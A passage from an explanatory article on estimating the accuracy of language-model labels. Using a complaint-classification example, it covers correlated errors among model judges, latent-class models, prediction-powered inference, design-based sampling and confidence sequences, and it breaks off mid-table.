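| Accuracy predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Actual accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

The prediction comes from a simulation in which each judge kept its own error rates, including a higher rate on items people disagreed on, but voted independently of the others.

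On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). Independent judges this accurate would almost never be unanimously wrong. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Changing the prompt's wording or the temperature made almost no difference. When the judges had to reason step by step before answering, their errors became more correlated and the majority's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

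The nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, so the low figure isn't due only to ambiguous items. Ambiguity could matter because if 45 people out of 100 disagree with the "correct" label, nine models that disagree with it too haven't clearly made a mistake.

A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks labels for online shopping products, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 votes, yet the panel beat every member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. It is hard to predict whether a panel will beat its best member on a new dataset, and without labels nobody knows which model is best.

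The value of agreement also depends on how many wrong answers are possible. On a maths problem, models that err independently will often give different wrong answers, so agreement is fairly good evidence that the answer is right. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues for consensus on such problems, but notes that no measure of agreement can detect an error when all the models give the same wrong answer. A yes-or-no feature has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong about a complaint always agree.

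### Better models with the same blind spots

Most of Kohli's judges are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes seem to overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses for 400 prompts. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three judges equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. On the same prompts, ten judges built from five small open-weight models were right only 63% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.18.

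Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one would expect. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. In each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues looked for shared errors using classifiers that read the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, false agreement rose slightly.

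Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent. Adding five small models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three frontier models from different companies reached 93.3% alone. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for those three. An analyst would need labels to find out which panel is more accurate on the complaints.

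Shared errors also distort comparisons between models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

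Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. A judge marks a wrong answer as right if the judge made the same mistake, so judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models because they sometimes marked those models' correct answers as wrong. A company that uses one model to choose between two others for reading complaints could therefore pick the one whose mistakes are more like the judge's.

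Votes from several models can also make a difference between groups look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 items with ten votes each and tested whether one system was better than another. The result was significant in 79% of the draws when they treated all 1,000 votes as separate observations, but in only 52% when they treated each item as one observation. If nine models read the same 5,000 complaints, the sample size is still 5,000.

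### Two explanations for the same 3,000 flags

The number of flags doesn't reveal how accurate they are. If θ is the prevalence, the share of complaints that a model flags is

θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

In the complaints example, the share of positive labels is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30. A prevalence of 40%, a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 100% also give 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.30.

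| | The example | The alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints that report a double charge | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Right flags | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| Wrong flags | 1,200 | 0 |
| Missed cases | 200 | 1,000 |
| Total flags | 3,000 | 3,000 |

In the example the report overstates the problem by half, and in the alternative it understates it by a quarter. Someone who saw only the flags couldn't tell the two cases apart, because they would have one known number and three unknown ones. Statisticians call the unknown numbers *not identifiable*. More complaints wouldn't help, and neither would rerunning a model that repeats its answers.

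### Estimating accuracy from the pattern of votes

Adding models produces more known numbers. Three models can answer yes or no in eight combinations, and the shares of these combinations add up to 100%, which leaves seven separate numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. If the models' errors are independent within the true cases and within the non-cases, the equations generally have two solutions. Each is the other with "yes" and "no" swapped, and the analyst keeps the one in which the models are better than chance.

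This is a *latent-class model*, so called because the true class of each complaint is hidden. The best-known version comes from Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979 for human observers. Their method works in rounds:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer for each complaint.
2. Estimate each model's error rates against the provisional answers.
3. Recalculate the probability that each complaint is a true case, giving more weight to models with lower error rates.
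4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The method works well when the voters are better than chance and err independently. Language models don't err independently, so the method counts their shared errors as evidence of accuracy. If three models always agreed and flagged 3,000 complaints, it would estimate that none of them ever errs and that the prevalence is 30%. More generally, the method finds whichever hidden grouping of the complaints best explains the votes. If all three models flag any complaint that mentions two payments, it will estimate how well they detect mentions of two payments.

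In Kohli's test, Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly worse than a simple majority, and 89.5% on AlphaNLI, slightly better. Researchers have since developed versions that allow for dependence, such as the one in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), but these need assumptions about the form of the dependence.

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) apply the idea to repeated runs of a single model. They had seven open-weight models judge 250 answers to reasoning questions ten times each, under three prompts. On the 150 easier items, ten runs gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The standard latent-class model, which treats runs as independent, underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Its 95%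 intervals for the false-acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts) never contained the true value.

The alternative, the *beta-binomial* model, gives each item its own probability of a "yes". Suppose the £40 subscription complaint has a 95% chance of being flagged in each run. It may then be flagged in all ten runs without being a true case, so the method doesn't have to count ten matching flags as ten pieces of evidence. The probabilities follow a beta distribution, with one extra parameter for the correlation between runs. The method generally needs at least five runs per item, and the language model must flag true cases more often than non-cases.

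On the easier items, about 90% of the new model's 95% intervals for the false-acceptance rate contained the true value. But the intervals were 53 percentage points wide on average, so most of them provided little information about the rate.

Zhang and Martinez also simulated a model with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, as in the complaints example, but set the true prevalence to 30%. The table shows the average estimate from ten runs.

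| Correlation between runs | Single run | Majority of ten runs | Beta-binomial model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37.2% | 29.9% | 29.4% |
| 0.25 | 37.3% | 34.4% | 28.8% |
| 0.50 | 37.6% | 36.6% | 28.4% |
| 0.75 | 37.5% | 37.2% | 35.3% |
| 0.90 | 38.2% | 38.2% | 38.2% |

The beta-binomial correction works well up to a correlation of about 0.5, but at 0.90 it does no better than a single run. With the standard prompt on the easier items, six of the seven real language models had correlations above 0.7, so the correction would probably fail for most of them.

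It also fails when the model barely distinguishes cases from non-cases. Zhang and Martinez measure this by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.75 for the complaints. In tests where this value was below 0.2, the estimated prevalence was off by 34 percentage points on average. An analyst would need some trusted labels to know whether her model scores that low.

### Contradictions that prove an error

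Some patterns of answers can occur only if a model is wrong, and they can be found without labels, even if the models' errors aren't independent. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) proposes checking whether any possible answer key would let every judge meet a required standard. If no key would, at least one judge falls short of the standard.

Suppose the company requires a sensitivity and specificity of at least 90%. One model flags 3,000 complaints and another flags 500.

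- The first model can wrongly flag at most 10% of the non-cases. To reach 3,000 flags, there have to be at least 2,223 true cases.
- The second model has to flag at least 90% of the true cases. With only 500 flags, there can be at most 555 of them.

The two can't both be true, so at least one model fails the standard, but the alarm can't be used to tell which one. In the example, 2,000 complaints report a double charge, so both models fail.

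Corrada-Emmanuel's own example contains an error. GPT-4 and a panel of people each graded 25 pairs of chatbot answers as a win for the first answer, a win for the second or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that no answer key lets both graders be more than half right on each of the three verdicts. But the published counts allow a key with 6 wins for the first answer, 14 for the second and 5 ties. With that key, GPT-4 would be right on 5, 10 and 5 of these, and the panel on 4, 14 and 3, so both would be more than half right on every verdict. The principle is still sound, but the software should search every possible key.

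The alarm also can't detect when models agree on a wrong answer. Gorbett and colleagues catch some of these cases by asking about a statement and its opposite separately, for example "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one is true, so if two models each label both statements as true, they share an error. For the complaints, the statements could be "the customer reports a double charge" and "the customer does not report a double charge". If two models each label both statements as true for each of 300 complaints, they share at least 300 errors.

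This gives a minimum, because two models can share an error without contradicting themselves. In Gorbett and colleagues' illustration, both models accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs. In six of those pairs, they also accept the true statement, and the check detects the contradiction. In the other four, they reject the true statement, so the check can't distinguish their answers from correct ones.

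### Using disagreement to choose what to read

Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement, because when two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them must be wrong. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project that used models to translate software. The team tried a second model only to save money, and found the project's first silently wrong translation when the two models disagreed on one piece of code.

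If the second model's errors have a correlation of 0.4 with the first's, as in the middle row of the earlier table, the two models would disagree on 1,440 complaints. The second model alone would flag 720 of these, including 108 of the 200 real cases that the first model missed. Someone reading those 720 would find a missed case in about every seven complaints, compared with one in 35 when reading unflagged complaints at random. The first model alone would flag the other 720, and 612 of those flags would be wrong. At 250 short complaints an hour, one person could read all 1,440 in about six hours.

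If there are too many disagreements to read, an analyst can rank them. A simple way is to start with the complaints that divide a panel most evenly. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) runs a second model on the first model's answer and measures how low a probability the second model assigns to it. This measure predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did on three benchmarks, and it takes only one pass through the second model.

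Some disagreements come from an unclear definition. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) points out that two careful people can read the same passage differently without either making an error. If the models keep disagreeing about customers who "may have been" charged twice, the analyst should decide whether those customers count and rewrite the criterion. Running one model several times with differently worded prompts can reveal the same problem.

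If the analyst read only the disagreements, she would miss the 588 complaints that both models wrongly flagged and the 92 that both should have flagged but didn't. She can't estimate the number of these shared errors from the disagreements, so she also has to read a random sample of the complaints on which the models agree.

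## Estimating error rates from a small number of trusted labels

Agreement between models can't reveal the errors they share, but a person who reads a random sample of complaints will find those errors about as often as they occur. A few hundred trusted labels are usually enough to estimate how often the model is wrong and to correct its count of 3,000, though not to identify the wrong flags among the complaints nobody read.

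### What 300 labels show on their own

Software should draw the sample at random, because the first 300 complaints in a file may all come from the same week. The analyst must also choose what to sample from. A sample of the flagged complaints measures precision, a sample of the unflagged ones measures how many cases the model missed, and a sample of all complaints measures prevalence.

Suppose a reader checks 300 random unflagged complaints and finds no missed cases. If 1% of the unflagged complaints were missed cases, the chance of drawing 300 without a single one would be

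0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If *n* random items contain no errors, we can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*. At that confidence level, finding no errors in 300 items means the rate is below about 1%, but a spot check of 30 items can only show that it is below about 10%.

In the complaints example, she would find some missed cases, since there are 200 among the 7,000 unflagged complaints. If she found nine in a sample of 300, her estimate would be 3%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 5.6%, or between about 110 and 390 missed cases in total. That range is wide, but much better than having no estimate.

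For prevalence, she would read 300 complaints drawn from all 10,000, and about 60 would report a double charge. The standard error of a share *p* from *n* labels is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.2 × 0.8/300), or 2.3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so she could report 20%, give or take 4.5 points. This estimate is already better than the model's 30%, and it doesn't use the model. The methods below try to get a narrower interval from the same 300 labels by also using the model's 10,000 verdicts.

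### Correcting the count with the model's error rates

The oldest method works backwards from the flags. It starts from the earlier formula for the share of complaints that a model flags, where θ is the true prevalence:

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and therefore

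θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the complaints, this is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15/0.75 = 0.20, the true prevalence.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language models that grade answers, and points out that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. With the error rates in the example, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of 60%, and below that the model flags too many complaints.

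The analyst doesn't know the sensitivity and specificity exactly, and errors in them carry over to the result. If her labels suggested a specificity of 82% instead of 85%, the corrected prevalence would be 17%. At 88%, it would be 23%. A similar error in the sensitivity matters much less here because true cases are a minority. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the combined variance:

[*r*(1 − *r*)/*N* + (1 − θ)² × *sp*(1 − *sp*)/*m*₀ + θ² × *se*(1 − *se*)/*m*₁] / (*se* + *sp* − 1)²

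Here *r* is the observed rate among *N* complaints, *se* and *sp* are the sensitivity and specificity, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of true cases and non-cases among the labels. With 300 random labels, *m*₁ is about 60 and *m*₀ about 240, so the variance is

(0.000021 + 0.000340 + 0.000060) / 0.5625 = 0.00075

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 2.7 points, which is worse than the 2.3 points from the labels alone. This is because the correction uses the labels only to estimate the two rates and leaves out the direct evidence that about 60 of 300 random complaints were true cases.

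The correction makes most sense when the error rates come from another source. If the company had 3,000 labels from last year, with the same mix of cases, the standard error would be about 1.0 point without anyone reading a new complaint. But the error rates would have to be the same this year.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the model's verdicts on the unlabelled items and use the labelled ones to measure how far off those verdicts are on average. For a share, the estimate is

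flag rate among the unlabelled − (flag rate among the labelled − true rate among the labelled)

The part in brackets is the *rectifier*. Say the model flagged 99 of the 300 labelled complaints (33%) and the reader found 66 true cases (22%). The rectifier is then 11 percentage points. The model flagged 2,901 of the other 9,700 complaints, or 29.9%, so subtracting the rectifier gives an estimate of 18.9%.

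The method requires the labelled complaints to be a random sample of the same collection, but it doesn't require the model to be accurate or its errors to follow any pattern. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the *difference estimator*, and Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regressions and other quantities.

With a mediocre model, subtracting the full rectifier adds noise. *PPI++* (2023) therefore introduces a weight λ that controls how much the estimate relies on the model:

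true rate among the labelled + λ × (flag rate among the unlabelled − flag rate among the labelled)

If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the labels, and if λ is 1, this is the original method. The model flagged 33% of the complaints in the sample but 29.9% overall, so the sample probably contained slightly too many true cases, and the estimate should come down a little from 22%. A flagged complaint is a true case 60% of the time and an unflagged one about 3% of the time, so each extra flagged complaint adds about 0.57 true cases to the sample. The best λ is slightly lower than 0.57, about 0.55, because the unlabelled set is finite. This gives an estimate of 22% − 0.55 × 3.1% = 20.3%. In practice, software estimates λ from the labelled sample.

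Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to work out the benefit in advance from the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. For the complaints:

- The variance of the true labels is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.
- The variance of the flags is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.
- The covariance is the share of complaints that are both true cases and flagged, minus the share expected by chance: 0.18 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.12.
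- The squared correlation between labels and flags is 0.12² / (0.16 × 0.21) = 0.43.

With 300 labels and 9,700 unlabelled complaints, the tuned method's variance is 1 − 0.43 × 0.97 = 0.58 times the variance from the labels alone, where 0.97 is the unlabelled share of the collection. The standard error falls from √(0.16/300) = 2.3 points to √(0.58 × 0.16/300) = 1.8 points. To get the same precision from labels alone, someone would have to read roughly 510 complaints (300/0.58).

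Chen and colleagues turn this into a rule of thumb: when there are many more unlabelled items than labelled ones, the number of labels needed falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation. A model with a squared correlation of 0.5 halves the number of labels needed, and one with 0.9 reduces it by 90%. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, get the same result for comparing two translation systems, using the correlation between the differences in human scores and the differences in automatic scores. An automatic score that tends to be low when human scores are high also reduces the number of labels needed, because λ can be negative.

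The method also works for differences between groups if the analyst labels a sample from each. In the earlier example about insincere apologies, 12% of complaints in each group expressed doubt, but the model's labels gave 25% for customers who left and 16% for those who stayed, a false difference of nine points. With 300 of the analyst's labels from each group, the corrected difference would be zero on average, give or take about 4 points.

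According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the guarantee depends on predictions made independently of the data used for the estimate. An analyst can easily break this condition by rewriting the prompt until the model does well on her 300 labels. The model will then have a lower error rate on those complaints than on the other 9,700, so her correction will be too small. She needs one set of labels for improving the prompt and another for the estimate.

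### Choosing which complaints to label

The analyst could get a more precise estimate than a simple random sample of the same size would give by sampling flagged and unflagged complaints separately. She could draw 150 of the 3,000 flagged complaints and 150 of the 7,000 unflagged ones. If 90 of the first group and 4 of the second were true cases, she would estimate 1,800 true cases among the flagged complaints and 187 among the unflagged ones, or 19.9% overall. If she pooled the two samples without accounting for their different chances of selection, she would report 94 out of 300, or 31%.

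| Use of 300 labels | Standard error | Equivalent number of random labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misclassification correction | 2.7 points | 210 |
| Random labels alone | 2.3 points | 300 |
| Prediction-powered, original | 2.1 points | 350 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 1.8 points | 510 |
| Half from flagged, half from unflagged | 1.5 points | 680 |

*Design-based supervised learning*, which Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, allows any sampling scheme with known probabilities and also works for regressions. An analyst could use it to check whether double charges are more common among phone customers after allowing for purchase size. This requires a value for every complaint, not just an overall share.

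The method gives each complaint a *pseudo-outcome*, as Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, explain:

*g* + (*R*/π) × (*Y* − *g*)

Here *g* is the predicted probability that the complaint is a true case, given the model's verdict and anything else the analyst knows about it. *R* is 1 if a person labelled the complaint and 0 otherwise, π is its probability of being selected for labelling, and *Y* is the person's label.

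A flagged complaint with *g* = 0.6 and a 3% chance of selection has a pseudo-outcome of 0.6 if nobody labels it, 0.6 + 0.4/0.03 = 13.9 if someone labels it a true case, and 0.6 − 0.6/0.03 = −19.4 if someone labels it a non-case. These values are right on average, even though they look absurd for something that is either 0 or 1. The expected value is 0.97 × 0.6 + 0.03 × 13.9 = 1 for a true case and 0.97 × 0.6 − 0.03 × 19.4 = 0 for a non-case. The analyst then runs her regression on the pseudo-outcomes as if they were the true labels.

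If *g* is a poor prediction, the estimate is less precise but still right on average. This requires π to be known and above zero for every complaint, so a reader can't just pick the complaints that look interesting. Nor can she read only the complaints on which two models disagree, because errors the models share would never be selected. Reading a random one in ten of the 1,440 disagreements and one in fifty of the rest would take about 315 labels and give every complaint a known chance of selection.

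### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when researchers skip these corrections. It used 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets that already had trusted labels. One task was to decide whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts with several prompts each, producing 13 million labels. The study then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, once with the trusted labels and once with each set of model labels. A conclusion counted as wrong if the difference was significant with only one of the two sets of labels, or significant with both but in opposite directions.

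GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, found a false difference in 26% of the cases where the trusted labels showed none. Where the trusted labels showed a difference, GPT-4o missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%, for a total error rate of 36%. The average of the 26% and 36% error rates is 31%. The same average was about 50% for the smallest models and would be 53% for completely random labels. When GPT-4o found a real difference, its estimate of the size was off by 41% on average.

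Some of these disagreements are less serious than they sound. A p-value of 0.04 with one set of labels and 0.06 with the other counts as a wrong conclusion, and error rates were highest, at close to 70%, for results near the 0.05 threshold. But errors also occurred with strong effects, and high accuracy didn't reliably prevent them. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 0.93 and still gave wrong conclusions half the time. All these models are old, and current ones probably do better, but a more accurate model can still make more errors in one group than in the other.

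A researcher could also cheat by trying a few models or prompts and reporting only the one that gave the desired result, and the paper would show no sign of it. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one of the combinations of model and prompt tested produced a statistically significant difference. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

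They also tested 21 ways of using between 25 and 1,000 trusted labels. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left the rate of false differences at 30 to 38%. Using 100 trusted labels and no model labels gave a rate of around 10%. Confidence-driven inference, a method related to tuned prediction-powered inference that chooses which texts people label, brought the rate down to the intended 5%, also with 100 labels. Design-based supervised learning reduced it as well. But these corrected methods missed far more real differences than mixing human and model labels without correction, by up to 60 percentage points.

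Accurate error bars on a small sample are usually wide. By the formulas of Chen and colleagues, detecting a difference between error rates of 12% and 15% four times out of five takes about 2,030 labels per group without a model's predictions, and about 1,160 with predictions whose squared correlation with the labels is 0.43. A comparison using 100 labels will miss most differences of that size.

Using 1,000 trusted labels alone gave the lowest overall error rate, about 20%, ahead of every method that used the model. In theory, the tuned corrections should do at least as well as the labels alone when samples are large, but they have to estimate additional quantities from the same few labels. Some of the tasks also had fewer than 2,500 texts, so labelling 1,000 didn't leave many for the model to add information about. With 10,000 complaints and 300 labels, a correction has more to gain, but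 an analyst should still calculate the estimate from the labels alone and be suspicious if the two estimates are far apart.

### When the judge is no better than the model it grades

The same methods can estimate a model's accuracy with a second model as the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much this can help. In their setting, each answer is either right or wrong, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on it, and people check a random sample of answers. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method that combines the verdicts with the human checks can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge provides. A slightly weaker version of the result holds when the judge gives graded scores instead.

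A small example makes the limit plausible. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers, and its mistakes are all rejections of right answers, so half of its rejections are false. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is then 0.44, so each trusted label is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.44) = 1.8 labels used without the judge. As the judge and the model both approach perfect accuracy, this figure rises towards two but never passes it.

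In experiments on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues rarely cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, and did so only when a state-of-the-art model judged much weaker models. This limit matters most for the newest models, since there may be no better model to judge them.

The theorem covers only unbiased methods that have people check a random sample of answers. Using the judge's verdicts to choose which answers people check could therefore save more labels, and accepting a small bias might reduce the total error.

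Dorner and colleagues also show why a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much its count needs correcting. A judge that is right 86% of the time can produce a count anywhere from 14 points too low to 14 points too high, depending on how its errors split between false positives and false negatives. The model in the complaints example has this accuracy, and its count is 10 points too high.

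### Readers who make mistakes or disagree

All of these methods treat the trusted labels as correct. If the true share of double charges is 20%, and the reader misses 3% of true cases and wrongly accepts 3% of non-cases, she will label 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 21.8% of complaints as double charges. This error of 1.8 percentage points is as large as the standard error of the tuned estimate, and reading more complaints won't reduce it.

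Chew and Williams address this by having two ordinary readers label a random sample and an expert settle the labels for a random part of it. They use the expert's decisions to correct the readers' labels, then use the corrected labels to correct the model's. The expert can spend most of her time on items where the readers disagree, but she must also check some where they agree, chosen with known probabilities, because both readers may have made the same mistake. In simulations and on a collection of Wikipedia comments, the typical error was 10 to 17% lower than when the analysis used only the expert's labels, provided the readers' labels were informative.

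This helps when there is an expert whose decision counts as final, but sometimes it isn't clear whose judgement should count. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model's scores for 1,600 news summaries with ratings from two groups of people. The average correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers. Both groups were internally consistent, so neither was answering at random. The experts' ratings depended partly on which system had written the summary, while the crowdworkers' depended on the news article and hardly at all on the system. The experts had also seen one another's scores before their final round, which may explain some of the difference. A correction based on the crowdworkers' labels would have looked reliable while moving the estimate towards something the experts weren't measuring. The company should therefore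 state who labelled the complaints, especially for a feature like "rude staff", where a manager and a customer could easily disagree.

### Definitions that change

Labels also depend on the definition the readers used. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) gave three models competing published definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech, and had them label the same texts under each. Switching definitions changed 2.9% to 61.0% of the labels on average, depending on the concept and model. Rewording a definition while keeping its rules the same changed 1.4% to 22.2%. Switching had the larger effect for every concept and model.

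The 61% is misleading because it comes from one-sentence claims that lacked the facts needed to apply some definitions of fake news. A more typical example is a dataset of American protests whose maintainers revised their definition of a protest between 2021 and 2024. The revision lowered the share of texts that counted as protests by 1.7 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Such a change can easily exceed the statistical uncertainty in a sample of 300.

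Suppose the company decides halfway through the project that customers who "may have been" charged twice now count. It has to rerun the model with the new definition, and someone has to recheck the 300 labels, or at least those for complaints that mention uncertainty. If the company changed only the prompt, the correction would count the new flags as errors and move the estimate back towards its value under the old definition.

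### Error rates that don't carry over to new data

A company that has paid for 300 labels will want to reuse them next month, but the accuracy of the new estimate depends on what has changed. If double charges rise from 20% to 40% of complaints and the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the model will flag 45%. The misclassification correction recovers the true rate, (0.45 − 0.15)/0.75 = 40%, while prediction-powered inference with last month's rectifier of 10 points gives 35%. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer the misclassification correction, which is the older method.

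But the error rates may change as well. Suppose the company launches a subscription, many more customers mention two payments, and specificity falls from 85% to 75%. If double charges still make up 20% of complaints, the model flags 38% of complaints, and the correction with the old rates gives (0.38 − 0.15)/0.75 = 31%, so double charges appear to have risen by half.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) studies this problem for judges that grade AI agents. It cites an earlier analysis in which three judges recognised 84 to 88% of successes when the agent's log was short but only 18 to 48% when it was long. A correction that uses average error rates will therefore underrate agents that take more steps. In a partly simulated test with four agents, such a correction was off by up to 24.5 percentage points, even though the error rates for the calibration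 data were known exactly, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. When people labelled a fresh random sample of each agent's own logs, the bias stayed below 0.3 points.

The alternative is to estimate a separate error rate for each type of log, but this needs many labels. With 48 types, even 4,800 labels gave enough data only for types that made up about 80% of the logs. Drawing a new random sample each month takes less work and doesn't depend on anyone guessing which differences matter. At the reading speeds in the earlier studies, reading 300 short complaints takes a little over an hour.

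### Rare features

Random labels are least informative when the feature is rare. If only 200 of the 10,000 complaints reported a double charge, 300 random complaints would contain about six such cases, far too few to estimate sensitivity. With the same sensitivity and specificity as before, the model would flag 1,650 complaints, and estimating its specificity at 83% instead of 85% would make the corrected prevalence negative. The squared correlation between flags and labels would be only 0.08, so prediction-powered inference would reduce the number of labels needed by only 8%.

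Precision is easier to measure, because the analyst can sample from the flags. If she labelled 300 of them, she would find that about 11% are right, give or take 3.5 points. Recall is harder because the model missed only 20 cases among the 8,350 unflagged complaints, and a random sample of 300 would contain none of them about half the time. If the sample contained none, she could only conclude, by the rule of three, that the model missed fewer than about 84 cases. Since it caught 180, its recall could be anywhere from 68% to 100%. She will usually learn more by searching for missed cases with a second model, and sampling its extra flags at a higher but known rate, than by labelling a few hundred more random complaints.

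When labels are this scarce, a little bias can be worth accepting. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the prevalence and the model's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a range that is plausible given the labels. This prevents a few unrepresentative labels from producing an extreme estimate. In their tests, the average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with other methods, and up to about 30% lower when they also let the error rates vary with the model's confidence. The gains were largest with the fewest labels, but they are modest, and the method does not guarantee that the estimate is right on average.

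### Stopping early

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance, but not necessarily when someone stops labeling complaints because the interval looks narrow enough or the result looks clear. Recalculating the interval after every label gives it many chances to miss the true value, and the person may stop at a point when it does. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recalculated the interval after each of 3,000 items. The interval contained the true value at every recalculation in only 53.5% of the audits.

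A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, so the analyst can check the results as often as she likes and stop at any time. One way to build it is with imaginary bets. For each possible prevalence, a gambler starts with £1 and bets against that value as the labels come in. If the value is the true one, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches £20 is at most 5%. At any moment, the interval contains all the values whose gamblers have less than £20. In the simulation, every interval contained the true value in 99.5% of the audits. The intervals were wider than ordinary ones, and the guarantee fails if the quantity being measured changes during the audit, for example because the provider updates the model.

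*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines this with a way to choose which items to label. As each item arrives, its method uses several models' verdicts and all earlier labels to predict how uncertain the human label is, and is more likely to send uncertain items to a person. Every item has some chance of selection, so the method can still detect errors where the models seem reliable. On Chatbot Arena, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, it needed about 870 labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method.

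Being able to stop at any time requires more labels, however. A fixed random sample of about 385 labels is always enough for an ordinary interval of that width, even without a model. For a single batch of 10,000 complaints, the analyst should decide in advance how many to label, label them all and calculate the interval once. A confidence sequence is more useful when complaints keep arriving and someone has to monitor the error rate for months.

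## Deciding what to accept and what a person must read

People's reading time is the most expensive part of checking, so the automatic checks should run first. Searching the complaints for the 3,000 quotations costs almost nothing, and an LLM judge could check whether each quotation supports its flag for about $6 in total. A person who reads 250 short complaints an hour would need 12 hours to read 3,000 and 40 hours to read all 10,000.

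### What each check removes

Suppose the text search rejects 200 of the 1,200 wrong flags, because the model made up their quotations, and rejects no correct ones. The support check then keeps 95% of the correct flags and 30% of the remaining 1,000 wrong ones.

| | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Recall |
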